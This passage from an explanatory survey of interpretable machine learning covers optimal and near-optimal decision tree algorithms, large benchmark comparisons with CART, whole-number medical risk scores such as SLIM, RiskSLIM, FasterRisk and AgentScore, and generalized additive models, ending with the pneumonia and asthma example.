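where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative cases in D, f is a feature, and γ = λn is the penalty per leaf measured in errors. The first term is the cost of stopping and predicting the majority label. The second is the cost of the best question followed by the best subtrees. When d is 0, only the first term is available.

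Suppose an illness causes a rash in children and a cough in adults. A clinic has records of 80 patients, ten for each combination of child or adult, rash or no rash, and cough or no cough. Half of the patients are ill. A decision tree may test up to two features on each path, and the penalty for each leaf equals the penalty for two errors.

| First question | Best cost for "yes" group | Best cost for "no" group | Total |
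| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (a single leaf) | – | – | 42 |
| Is the patient a child? | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Is there a rash? | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Is there a cough? | 12 | 12 | 24 |

To fill in the second row, the computer tries each option on the 40 children. Stopping there gives 20 errors plus 2 for the single leaf, a total of 22. Asking about a cough still leaves 20 errors and needs two leaves, for a total of 24. Asking about a rash leaves no errors, so the total is 4 for the two leaves. The calculation for the adults is the same with the two symptoms swapped.

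In the third row, 30 of the 40 patients with a rash are ill. Stopping there gives a total of 12, from 10 errors plus 2 for the leaf, and asking either remaining question would give 14, so stopping is best. Because 12 already exceeds the total of 8 in the row above, branch and bound can reject "rash" as the first question without examining the patients who have no rash.

The computer also reaches some groups more than once. Splitting on age and then rash produces the same group of children with a rash as splitting on rash and then age, so the computer solves that group once and reuses the answer. This saves little work here but more in deeper trees, because four conditions can occur in 24 orders.

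A greedy learner would start with the rash or the cough, because children and adults are equally likely to be ill and asking about age first gains no information. Limited to two questions per path, it would misclassify 20 of the 80 patients. With a third question, it would classify every patient correctly but would need six leaves, while the optimal tree has four.

Nijssen and Fromont warned that DL8 (2007), their early program of this type, could run out of memory. Its successor, DL8.5 (2020), added branch and bound. GOSDT (2020), the program that found the nine-leaf tree for Monk 2, penalizes each leaf. MurTree (2022) instead strictly limits the number of nodes, and it has a special fast routine for subtrees of depth two. STreeD (2023) extends the approach to objectives other than accuracy.

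The running time of these programs grows in proportion to the number of cases, but exponentially with the number of yes-or-no features and the size of the tree. Van der Linden and colleagues found that STreeD could fit trees of depth four to 100,000 cases with 250 such features, or to a million cases with 150, within minutes. Fitting them to 100,000 cases with 300 features took more than two hours.

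### Searching only the top of the tree

Exact search spends much of its time on the lower levels of the tree, where there are the most possibilities and seemingly the least to gain. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) examined the near-optimal trees for six datasets and counted how many of their splits a greedy learner would also have chosen. The share generally rose towards the leaves.

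The SPLIT algorithm searches the first few levels of the tree thoroughly and estimates the rest. For each promising arrangement of questions at the top, it completes the tree greedily and scores the result. After choosing the best top, it can replace each greedy completion with an exact search over the cases that reach that point, which is fast because few levels remain. For trees of depth five with k features, the running time grows roughly as k³, while an exact search of the whole tree may have to examine on the order of (2k)⁵ subproblems. A simpler version, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead one question at a time. It tries each possible first question with greedy completions, keeps the one that scores best, and repeats the process in each branch. Its running time grows as k².

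On 17,379 hourly records of bicycle hire in Washington, with 99 yes-or-no features, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one. Babbar and colleagues report that their algorithms were often more than 100 times faster than competing methods. The advantage disappears when the penalty is so high that the best tree has only a few leaves, because every method then finishes in about a second.

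SPLIT lost little accuracy. With a penalty of 0.001 per leaf, its scores on the training data were within about 0.001 of the optimum, the equivalent of one additional error per thousand cases. Its scores on test data were also close to GOSDT's. SPLIT cannot score worse on the training data than a greedy tree grown under the same constraints, but it does not prove how close its tree is to the best one. Researchers can measure that gap only where exact search finishes, so the gap is least certain on the large problems where SPLIT would be most useful.

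Like the rule-list methods, all these programs run fastest when numerical features are already divided into a few ranges. Babbar and colleagues chose the cut points by first training a boosted model, a sum of many one-question trees, and keeping only the thresholds it used. On samples of 2,000 cases from four datasets, this reduced the number of possible yes-or-no features from 3,000–5,000 to 40–60, with almost no change in the final score.

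### The test on 109 datasets

Van der Linden and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far, using 109 public datasets with two possible labels and between 250 and 100,000 cases. They cut each numerical feature at ten quantiles (points that divide the cases into groups of roughly equal size) and gave CART and STreeD the same yes-or-no features. They split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. For each method, they chose the tree size by cross-validation, which repeats this kind of split within the training data.

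With the same depth limit for both methods, the optimal trees were on average 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the greedy ones at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. All three differences were statistically significant. Babbar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the gap reached 10 points on some datasets.

Without a depth limit, CART did slightly better on average than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times larger. Similarly, in the clinic, the greedy learner needed more questions to reach the same accuracy.

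Earlier studies disagreed mostly because they set different depth limits. Researchers who proposed new optimal methods usually gave CART the same limit, as Bertsimas and Dunn did, and found that their own methods did better. In 2021, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that CART often did better, and questioned whether the competing trees deserved the name "optimal". But they had let CART grow to a depth of 30, while the results they used for Bertsimas and Dunn's method stopped at depth four. They also set GOSDT's penalty so high that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset. Both kinds of study reported their own figures correctly, but they made different comparisons. Only a comparison at equal size is relevant to someone who intends to read the tree.

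Even comparing trees at equal depth is imperfect, because two trees of depth five can have very different numbers of leaves. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore also averaged the error over every size limit from one to sixteen leaves. Optimal trees had significantly lower error than CART on this measure too.

The advantage was less certain in two follow-up tests. The first used the original numbers instead of ranges, on the 92 datasets where the exact search finished within 24 hours. The average lead was similar, at 1.2 points for depth three and 1.4 for depth four, but it was no longer statistically significant. The second used balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight regardless of how common each is. The lead fell to 0.8 points at depth four and 0.9 at depth five. CART had the better average rank at depth five, so a few datasets with large gains for optimal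 trees evidently account for much of the average lead there.

The sample also suits exact search. To keep the running time manageable, the researchers accepted only datasets with at most 50 features, no more than eight of them numerical. The results are therefore weak evidence about data with hundreds of features, where exact search may not finish.

### Overfitting, tuning and more data

One old objection to optimal trees is that they fit the training data too well. In 1995 Dietterich argued that a program that examines every possible model is more likely to find a small pattern that arose by chance. Van der Linden and colleagues found that this happens without tuning the tree's size. On small training sets, untuned optimal trees of depth three were less accurate on new cases than greedy trees with the same limit. With tuning, the optimal trees were more accurate at every training-set size.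 They were also less affected when the researchers added errors to the features or labels of artificial data.

The tuning method mattered less. Five methods, including limiting the depth, the number of nodes and the minimum number of cases per leaf, gave about the same accuracy. Tuning the depth was by far the fastest but produced larger trees.

The choice of measure to optimise did matter. Greedy learners do badly if they choose splits by accuracy. Suppose 30 of 100 patients are ill, and a question divides them into two groups of 50, with 8 ill in one and 22 in the other. Most patients in both groups are still healthy, so the number of errors stays at 30 and the split doesn't improve accuracy. Greedy programs therefore use entropy or a similar measure, which rewards a split whenever the proportion of ill patients differs between the groups. An optimal program scores the whole tree, so it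 can optimise accuracy directly. In the 109-dataset study, optimal trees trained for accuracy did significantly better on new cases than optimal trees trained on entropy.

Costa and Pedreira suggested in 2023 that the difference between greedy and optimal trees would shrink with more data. Van der Linden and colleagues tested this on artificial data generated from known trees of depth three. With more than 1,000 training cases, CART without a depth limit matched the perfect accuracy of the optimal trees but used 11 leaves instead of 8. With a depth limit, CART's accuracy levelled off at 98%, and it did not recover the true tree even when allowed a depth of four. More data could not help, because it only strengthened the support for the same greedy splits.

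The difference in size was far greater on real data. With 10,000 training cases from an electricity-price dataset, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred. CART improved with more data and overtook the small optimal trees, but on the largest datasets its trees reached tens of thousands of nodes. Someone who has plenty of data and cares only about accuracy has little reason to restrict the tree to eight leaves, and could use a random forest instead.

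### Adding up several small trees

Some patterns make any single tree large, even an optimal one. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an outcome that rises by one if the first feature is positive, and by another one if the second and third are both positive. Two small trees added together can represent this, with one split in the first tree and two in the second. A single tree needs at least five splits, because it has to repeat the second pattern on both sides of the split on the first feature. In general, the number of leaves in the single tree is the product of the numbers in the separate trees, so three effects with four leaves each would need 64 leaves instead of 12.

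The FIGS algorithm grows several trees together and adds up their outputs. At each step it considers splitting any leaf of any existing tree or starting a new tree. It then makes the single split that most reduces the residuals, the differences between the true outcomes and the current predictions. The user sets a limit on the total number of splits.

Tan and colleagues compared FIGS with CART and other rule-based methods on 15 datasets. With very few splits, FIGS was the most accurate on average. On two of the larger datasets, one on credit and one on repeat offending, it had a higher AUC than a random forest of 100 trees despite using fewer than 15 splits. They also built decision aids for children's emergency care from three datasets. At the same rate of detecting serious cases, FIGS and a variant of it correctly cleared up to 20% more of the other patients than CART did.

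FIGS is still greedy and has no guarantee on the quality of its result. Tan and colleagues tried to include GOSDT in their comparison, but their datasets were too large for it. Their results therefore show that a sum of trees can be a better form of model than a single tree, but not that FIGS would beat an optimal tree with the same number of splits.

A sum of trees is also harder to read than a single tree of the same size, since each prediction combines one leaf from every tree. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, objects that FIGS can use the same feature in several trees, so one tree may raise the prediction while another lowers it for nearly the same cases. The paper's alternative allows each original feature to appear in only one tree, which makes it easier to see where a feature affects the prediction but rules out some combinations.

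### Optimal trees in large ensembles

If optimal trees are individually better, a model that combines many of them might also be better. Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Boosting Revisited*, using boosting on 20 datasets. Boosting trains trees one after another, giving more weight to cases that earlier trees got wrong, and combines their votes. The study focused on methods that recalculate every tree's voting weight whenever they add a new tree.

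Optimal trees helped only in the first few rounds of boosting. By the end of training, ensembles of optimal trees were usually less accurate than ensembles of CART trees, at every depth tested and on nearly all the datasets. AdaBoost, an older method that fixes each tree's weight when it adds the tree, did about equally well with either kind.

Akkerman and colleagues suspect that optimal trees are too similar to one another. Voting works best when the trees make different mistakes, and the flaws of greedy trees may provide some of that variety. Recalculating the weights could reduce the variety further by removing the weaker trees that differ most from the rest. This explanation is a conjecture, but the accuracy results alone give little reason to use exact search when nobody will read the individual trees.

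## How are whole-number risk scores learned from data?

A risk score adds up several contributions, as a sum of small trees does, but the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. A short table then converts the total into a probability.

For most of the last century, either experts agreed on the points for these scores and checked them against data afterwards, as with CHADS₂, or statisticians fitted a logistic regression and rounded its coefficients. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, quote the rounding method used for SAPS II, a 1993 score for the risk of death in intensive care. Its developers multiplied each coefficient by 10 and rounded to the nearest whole number.

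### What rounding does to a model

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give an example with coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the three weakest features vanish. A common remedy is to scale the coefficients first so that the largest becomes 5, which gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. All six features survive, but the risks can go badly wrong. Suppose the intercept, the starting value before any points, is −2, which scales and rounds to −7. The usual formula, risk = 1/(1 + e^(−total)), then gives:

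| Patient | Original model | Plain rounding | Scaling, then rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the features | 12% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Only the three weakest | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| Only the three strongest | 76% | 73% | 98% |

Plain rounding halves the second patient's risk. Scaling keeps the three patients in the right order, but it makes every total about 3.4 times too large, which pushes their risks towards 0% and 100%.

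In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) measured this damage on six public datasets, with at most five features per score. They also tried unit weights, which give every selected feature one point for or against, as Burgess did for parole in 1928. They reported AUC and calibration error, the average gap between the predicted risk and the observed rate among people with the same score. The table shows both measures on held-out data for four of the datasets. The last column shows their own method, RiskSLIM, which chooses the whole numbers directly.

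| Task | Plain rounding | Scaling, then rounding | Unit weights | RiskSLIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-arrest after prison | 0.555, 7.3% | 0.692, 24.2% | 0.698, 21.8% | 0.699, 2.4% |
| Income over $50,000 | 0.787, 10.5% | 0.813, 19.5% | 0.814, 25.4% | 0.854, 2.6% |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.890, 22.1% | 0.951, 8.0% | 0.969, 19.9% | 0.989, 1.8% |
| Breast cancer | 0.832, 10.5% | 0.846, 16.2% | 0.842, 8.5% | 0.843, 5.0% |

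In predicting re-arrest, unit weighting ranked people as well as RiskSLIM did, but its predicted probabilities were off by more than 20 percentage points on average. AUC alone would not show this error, and calibration alone can also mislead. On a telemarketing dataset, plain rounding removed every feature, so the model gave everyone the same risk, 11.9%. Because 11.3% of the people accepted the offer, this model had the lowest calibration error of any method on the training data.

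These recipes may be cruder than real practice, where experts help select features and adjust the points. Ustun and Rudin also found that a more careful form of rounding did much better. They rounded 1,100 different regressions, adjusted the points one at a time until the fit stopped improving, and kept the best result. This method matched RiskSLIM's AUC on income and telemarketing but reached only 0.676 on re-arrest. Much of the loss in performance therefore comes from rounding a single model without checking the effect.

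### SLIM: points for a yes-or-no decision

The 2015 method, called SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), avoids rounding by searching over whole numbers from the start. Let s(x) = λ₀ + λ₁x₁ + … + λₚxₚ be a person's score, where λⱼ is the number of points for feature j, and let yᵢ be 1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one. SLIM solves

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ s(xᵢ) ≤ 0] + C₀ · (number of features with points) + ε Σⱼ |λⱼ|

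with every λⱼ a whole number, for instance from −10 to 10. The first term is the share of cases on the wrong side of zero, and C₀ is the penalty per feature. The last term is too small to outweigh the other two, and only breaks ties, so that SLIM awards 1 and 1 rather than 2 and 2 when both make the same predictions.

An integer-programming solver needs these counts as linear constraints. SLIM gives each case an error variable ψᵢ that is 0 or 1, and requires

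Mᵢψᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ s(xᵢ)

where γ is a small positive number such as 0.1. If the score is on the wrong side, the right-hand side is positive and ψᵢ has to be 1. Mᵢ must be large enough for the constraint to hold in that case. Because the points have fixed limits, the computer can work out how large, which speeds up the search. Similar variables record which features have points, so users can add requirements such as "at most five features".

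Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted a screening score for sleep apnoea with at most five features, false alarms for no more than 20% of healthy patients, and no points that contradicted known risk factors. After an hour of computing on 1,922 patient records, SLIM produced this score:

| Item | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
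| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

SLIM predicts sleep apnoea when a patient's total is above 1. In cross-validation it detected 61.4% of cases, with false alarms for 20.9% of healthy patients. This was slightly over the limit, which was enforced only on the training data. Lasso and Elastic Net, two standard sparse regression methods, also met the doctors' requirements but detected 29.3% and 44.2% of cases. Lasso had a lower false-alarm rate (8.6%), so the difference in detection overstates SLIM's advantage over it, but SLIM detected more cases than either method at every false-alarm rate tested. Ridge regression, using 30 features, detected 66.0% with about as many false alarms as SLIM.

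The doctors summarised the score as flagging a man for any one of age, high blood pressure or a body mass index of 30, and a woman for a body mass index of 40 together with age or high blood pressure. Their summary leaves out women over 60 with high blood pressure, whom the score flags whatever their weight because 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. People can misstate what even a five-item score does, but anyone can find the mistake by adding up the points.

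### RiskSLIM: points that give probabilities

SLIM answers only yes or no, and its totals need not rank patients well away from the chosen cut-off. RiskSLIM, from the 2016 paper, replaces the error count with the logistic loss:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ s(xᵢ))) + C₀ · (number of features with points)

For each case, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If a patient falls ill, a predicted risk of 12% gives a loss of 2.1, and 24% gives 1.4. Minimising the loss therefore favours accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking.

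The loss is hard to minimize because it is curved and evaluating it requires going through all the data. RiskSLIM approximates it from below with straight-line functions called cutting planes. Each is tangent to the loss and never rises above it, because the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped.

A small example is a score with one feature and no intercept, where four people have the feature and three of them are ill. Ignoring the penalty, their average loss is 0.693 if the feature gets 0 points and 0.799 if it gets 3. The tangent at 0 slopes downwards and the tangent at 3 slopes upwards. They cross near 1.1, so the computer tries 1 point and finds a loss of 0.563. The loss can never be lower than a tangent, and at 2 points the tangent from 3 is 0.596, which is worse than the loss at 1, so the computer rejects 2 without evaluating it. The tangents rule out all the other whole numbers in the same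 way, so three evaluations are enough to prove that 1 point is optimal.

With several features, the tangents become planes, and finding the best whole numbers under them is hard. The textbook method solves this problem exactly, adds a plane at the solution and repeats. On artificial data with 20 features and 50,000 cases, it stalled at the 86th round and still had a poor risk score after six hours. RiskSLIM instead adds planes during a single branch-and-bound search. In each region of possible scores, it solves an easier version of the problem that allows fractions. If the solution gives a feature 2.4 points, for example, it splits the region into "2 or fewer" and "3 or more". If the solution has only whole numbers, it adds a plane there. On the same data, RiskSLIM came within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and found the optimum in just under four hours.

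The search uses the data only to compute each new cutting plane, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of cases. The number of features is the bottleneck. RiskSLIM proved its five-feature score optimal on two of the six public datasets, with 20 minutes allowed for each. On the spam dataset, it could not rule out a score with an objective up to 27.8% lower. Ustun and Rudin also worked with Massachusetts General Hospital to build 2HELPS2B, a seizure score for intensive care, using RiskSLIM.

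### FasterRisk: search first, round later

Liu and colleagues gave up the proof of optimality for speed. FasterRisk works in three steps.

One method begins with a beam search for a good sparse model with fractional coefficients. The search starts with no features, tries adding each one, keeps the ten most promising models, refits them, and repeats until they reach the size limit. A greedy search would keep only one model at each stage. Lasso produces sparse models by shrinking all the coefficients until some reach zero, which also distorts those that remain. Beam search avoids this distortion by limiting the number of features directly.

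FasterRisk then builds a pool of alternative models. It removes one feature from the best model, tries up to 50 replacements and refits the coefficients. By default, it keeps any model whose loss is at most 30% higher than the best model's.

Finally it converts each model in the pool to whole numbers. It tries 20 multipliers, scaling the coefficients by each before rounding, and then divides by the same multiplier m when computing the risk:

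risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + total points)/m))

In the first example, scaling inflated the three patients' totals and distorted their risks. Dividing those totals by 3.45 gives risks of 12%, 30% and 76%, close to the original 12%, 24% and 76%.

FasterRisk also rounds the coefficients one after another instead of all at once. At each step it picks the coefficient and direction that add least to an upper bound on the extra loss, so a later rounding can offset an earlier one. Liu and colleagues proved that the total loss rises by at most

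√( n Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢ xᵢⱼ)² uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) )

where uⱼ is the fractional part of coefficient j and lᵢ limits how steeply the loss can change for case i. The factor uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) is zero for a coefficient that is already whole and largest for one that ends in a half.

FasterRisk finished within five minutes on all nine datasets tested. RiskSLIM, with a limit of 15 minutes, timed out on income scores with more than four features, COMPAS scores with more than two and loan-default scores with more than one. FasterRisk also had the higher AUC in nearly all the comparisons, even when RiskSLIM had an hour. FasterRisk can beat RiskSLIM despite being approximate rather than exact, partly because RiskSLIM often ran out of time. The multiplier m also gives FasterRisk many more scores to choose from, while RiskSLIM optimizes only over scores with m fixed at 1.

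A later comparison by another group was less one-sided. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, tested FasterRisk and RiskSLIM on eight hospital prediction tasks. FasterRisk had the higher mean AUC, 0.68 against 0.66, because it scored much higher on two tasks. RiskSLIM scored higher on four, and they tied on the other two.

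### A published score worked by hand

FasterRisk produced the following score from a dataset of 961 breast lesions. The score estimates the chance that a lesion is malignant in a patient already referred for biopsy, and its AUC on test data was 0.853.

| Item | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
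| Age 60 or over | 3 |

| Total | −7 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 6.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 17.9% | 22.8% | 28.6% | 35.2% | 42.4% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

A 65-year-old with an oval, sharply defined lesion scores −2 − 5 + 3 = −4, which corresponds to a risk of 13.8%. The table implies w₀ = −2 and m ≈ 3.27, and substituting these values into the formula gives the same risk, 1/(1 + exp(6/3.27)) ≈ 0.138. If the lesion were irregular instead of oval, the total would be 2 and the risk 50%.

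The 71.4% in the table's last column is the risk at exactly 5 points. A patient over 60 with an irregular, spiculated lesion has 9 points, for which the formula gives about 89%. The table therefore understates the risk for the patients most likely to have cancer.

The pool for the same data includes a score that leaves out oval shape and adds a point for patients aged 45 or over. Its test AUC is 0.859, so the data give little reason to prefer either score, and a radiologist could choose the one that makes more medical sense.

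### Who chooses the cut-points?

Like the rule and tree methods, SLIM, RiskSLIM and FasterRisk usually start from cut-points set in advance. The search can instead choose among all the observed values, perhaps with a limit on the number of cut-points per variable, but this produced 1,917 features for the loan-default data, where RiskSLIM had the most difficulty. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2024 method by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio that chooses the cut-points and the number of points each feature receives together, in one optimisation problem.

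AutoScore, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, is simpler. It ranks the variables, divides the chosen ones into ranges and gives each range a non-negative number of points. The evidence on its accuracy is mixed. AutoScore did so poorly on some of Liu and colleagues' datasets that they moved its results to an appendix to keep their charts readable. On the eight hospital tasks, however, it had a mean AUC of 0.72, the highest of any scoring method.

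Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues had language models propose the items. In their system, AgentScore, one agent running on GPT-5 suggests rules in a restricted format that allows thresholds, ratios, changes over time and short "and/or" combinations. This agent receives summary statistics but no individual patient records. Ordinary software then tests each rule and discards any that predict poorly or overlap too much with rules already accepted. A second agent rejects rules that make no clinical sense, and a third assembles a short checklist in which every rule is worth one point. The software then evaluates the checklist on validation data.

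One checklist, for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, uses FEV₁, the volume of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the expected value:

| Rule | Points |
| --- | --- |
| FEV₁ at least 15% below the best of the past five years | 1 |
| FEV₁ at 50% or less | 1 |
| FEV₁ at 30% or less | 1 |
| Intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 at home | 1 |

Two points mean high risk. Anyone with an FEV₁ of 30% or less satisfies both the second and third rules, which is enough to be at high risk. Overlapping rules therefore have the same effect as unequal weights, even though every rule is worth the same number of points.

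AgentScore's mean AUC was 0.71, against 0.68 for FasterRisk, 0.66 for RiskSLIM and 0.62 for an earlier method that optimises checklists exactly. Some of that lead may come from the ratios and trends, which the other methods did not have as inputs. Logistic regression reached 0.72. AutoScore outperformed AgentScore on six of the eight tasks, but its scores are longer and use unequal points. The software checks were important, since a language model working without them reached only 0.59.

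In two tests on patients from other institutions, AgentScore's checklists had a higher AUC than established clinical scores and guidelines. Eighteen clinicians also compared four checklists with matching FasterRisk scores, assuming both were equally accurate, and in 81% of the comparisons they preferred to deploy the checklist. The study did not measure whether they made fewer mistakes with it.

### Where adding up points fails

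A risk score can have a good AUC at a new hospital and still give incorrect probabilities. In the breast data, 46% of the lesions were malignant. Suppose another hospital sends more patients for biopsy, so that only 20% of its lesions are malignant, but malignant and benign lesions look the same as before. The odds of cancer at every score are then about 0.29 times what they were, so a printed risk of 50% should be about 22%. The AUC stays the same because the order of the patients has not changed. In this case, the hospital could keep the points and replace the table of risks. If the features mean something different there, for instance because its radiologists use "irregular" more freely, the points may need changing too.

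Risk scores also leave out interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. For the illness that causes a rash in children and a cough in adults, no score based on age group, rash and cough can classify everyone correctly. The rash must be worth more points than the cough to separate a child who has only a rash from one who has only a cough, but the cough must be worth more than the rash to separate the equivalent adults. A tree with four leaves can classify everyone correctly. A modeller can add "child with a rash" to the score as a separate item, but must first suspect the interaction or search through many combinations.

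Predictions jump at each threshold, as in rule lists, and stay constant between thresholds even if the true risk varies. On the breast score, a patient with an oval, sharply defined lesion has a risk of 6.0% at age 59, 13.8% at 60, and still 13.8% at 90. More thresholds would make the steps smaller but the score longer. With a threshold at every observed age, the points for age would trace a curve, and the score would be a generalized additive model.

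## How do modern additive models work, and can their curves be trusted?

A modern generalized additive model (GAM) has the same form as the 1986 original:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each f is a shape function, a curve that gives one feature's contribution at each value of that feature, and β₀ is a baseline. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the probability p of a yes, and g converts it into log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. For a quantity such as a house price, g usually leaves E[y] unchanged.

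Suppose a model of the risk of death has a baseline log-odds of −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 10%. A patient's age adds 0.8, blood pressure subtracts 0.3 and temperature adds 0.5. The total is −2.2 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = −1.2, and the risk is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. Because contributions are added to the log-odds, their effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Adding 0.8 takes one patient from 10% to 20% and another from 50% to 69%.

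A sum of single-feature curves has the same blind spot as a risk score, because it leaves out interactions. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added terms that depend on two features at once:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A GA2M adds a second sum, covering only a few selected pairs of features, to the sum of single-feature terms. "Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions", which introduced the name, argues that people can still read the model because a heat map can show any two-feature term. Three-feature terms can't be plotted as simply.

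### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used GA2M that builds its curves from thousands of tiny decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released it as part of *InterpretML*, a free software package from Microsoft.

The program first sorts each feature's values into narrow bins and sets every curve to zero. It then fits a small tree to the residuals using only one feature. It multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate, adds the result to that feature's curve and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature, it starts again with the first.

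Suppose the model predicts days in hospital. Patients over 70 stay three days longer than the current model predicts, and the others stay one day less. A tree for age splits at 70 and, with a learning rate of 0.01, raises the age curve by 0.03 days above 70 and lowers it by 0.01 days below. The algorithm then fits a tree for the next feature to the remaining errors. Nori and colleagues recommended 5,000 rounds at this rate for the best results. Because the steps are so small, the order of the features hardly matters, and the model spreads an effect across correlated features instead of assigning it all to the first one.

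*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains that each tree in ordinary boosting searches all the features for the best split, so a tree with several splits can combine features. In an EBM, by contrast, all the trees for age add up to a single curve. The program can then discard the trees and keep a table with one number per bin. To make a prediction, it only has to look up the numbers and add them.

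Hastie and Tibshirani's original procedure also cycled through the features, but it fitted smooth curves. Later statisticians often used smoothing splines, which join simple curved pieces and penalise sharp bends. Splines change gradually, whereas a curve made of trees can jump between bins.

### Finding the pairs that matter

With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, and fitting a full term for each would take too long. Lou and colleagues devised a quicker test called FAST, which starts from the residuals of the finished single-feature model. For each pair, it cuts each feature's range in two, which divides the cases into four groups, and predicts the average residual in each group. It tries every combination of cut points and records the lowest squared error. Running totals, computed once, give the sums for any four groups without another pass through the data. FAST then ranks the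 pairs by how much they reduce the error.

The clinic example, in which an illness causes a rash in children and a cough in adults, shows why this works. For the 80 patients, the best additive model predicts 1 for those with both symptoms, 0 for those with neither, and 0.5 for the 40 with only one. Those 40 have residuals of +0.5 or −0.5, so the squared errors add up to 10. FAST then compares the three pairs:

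| Pair | Average residuals in the four groups | Squared error left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age and rash | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | 5 |
| Age and cough | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | 5 |
| Rash and cough | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |

FAST ranks the two pairs that include age first, and a model that includes both predicts all 80 patients perfectly. Unlike a greedy tree, FAST places both cuts at once, so it detects the role of age.

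The test can also pick the wrong pair. Lou and colleagues warn that a pair may look important only because one of its features is correlated with a feature in the true pair.

### The asthma curve

The best-known argument for these models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule learner trained on the same kind of data had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

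Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. If hospitals had used a model with this pattern to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that was keeping them alive.

The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients, even though they knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from a network, because they worried about similar patterns they had not noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received prompt treatment and therefore looked low-risk.

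Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% had died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also studied a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The AUCs for both were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
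| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The differences on pneumonia are small. Much of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression seems to come from how the two models treat numeric variables. Logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as ages 64 to 68, and the GA2M's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used the same ranges.

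The pneumonia model has 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of features. Its asthma term showed that the model had learned the old pattern, in which asthma lowers the predicted risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, an expert can fix this by deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it does not bias the other predictions, because the software shifts every term to average zero over the training patients. Retraining without the asthma column would be less safe, since a correlated feature such as chronic lung disease could pick up the same effect.

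Testing on these records can't confirm that the correction is right, because asthmatic patients in the test data also went to intensive care and survived. A corrected model would therefore look slightly less accurate. The new value has to come from medical knowledge about what happens to such patients without intensive care.

The asthma term is also a weak test of whether the method can reveal unknown problems, because Caruana and colleagues knew what to look for. Better evidence comes from two effects that the original project had missed. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected, but had not confirmed, that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve also exposed a gap in the data. It was flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute because the records contained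 no values in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as 0, the same as missing ones, and 91% of patients had a 0.

### A model with 4,456 terms

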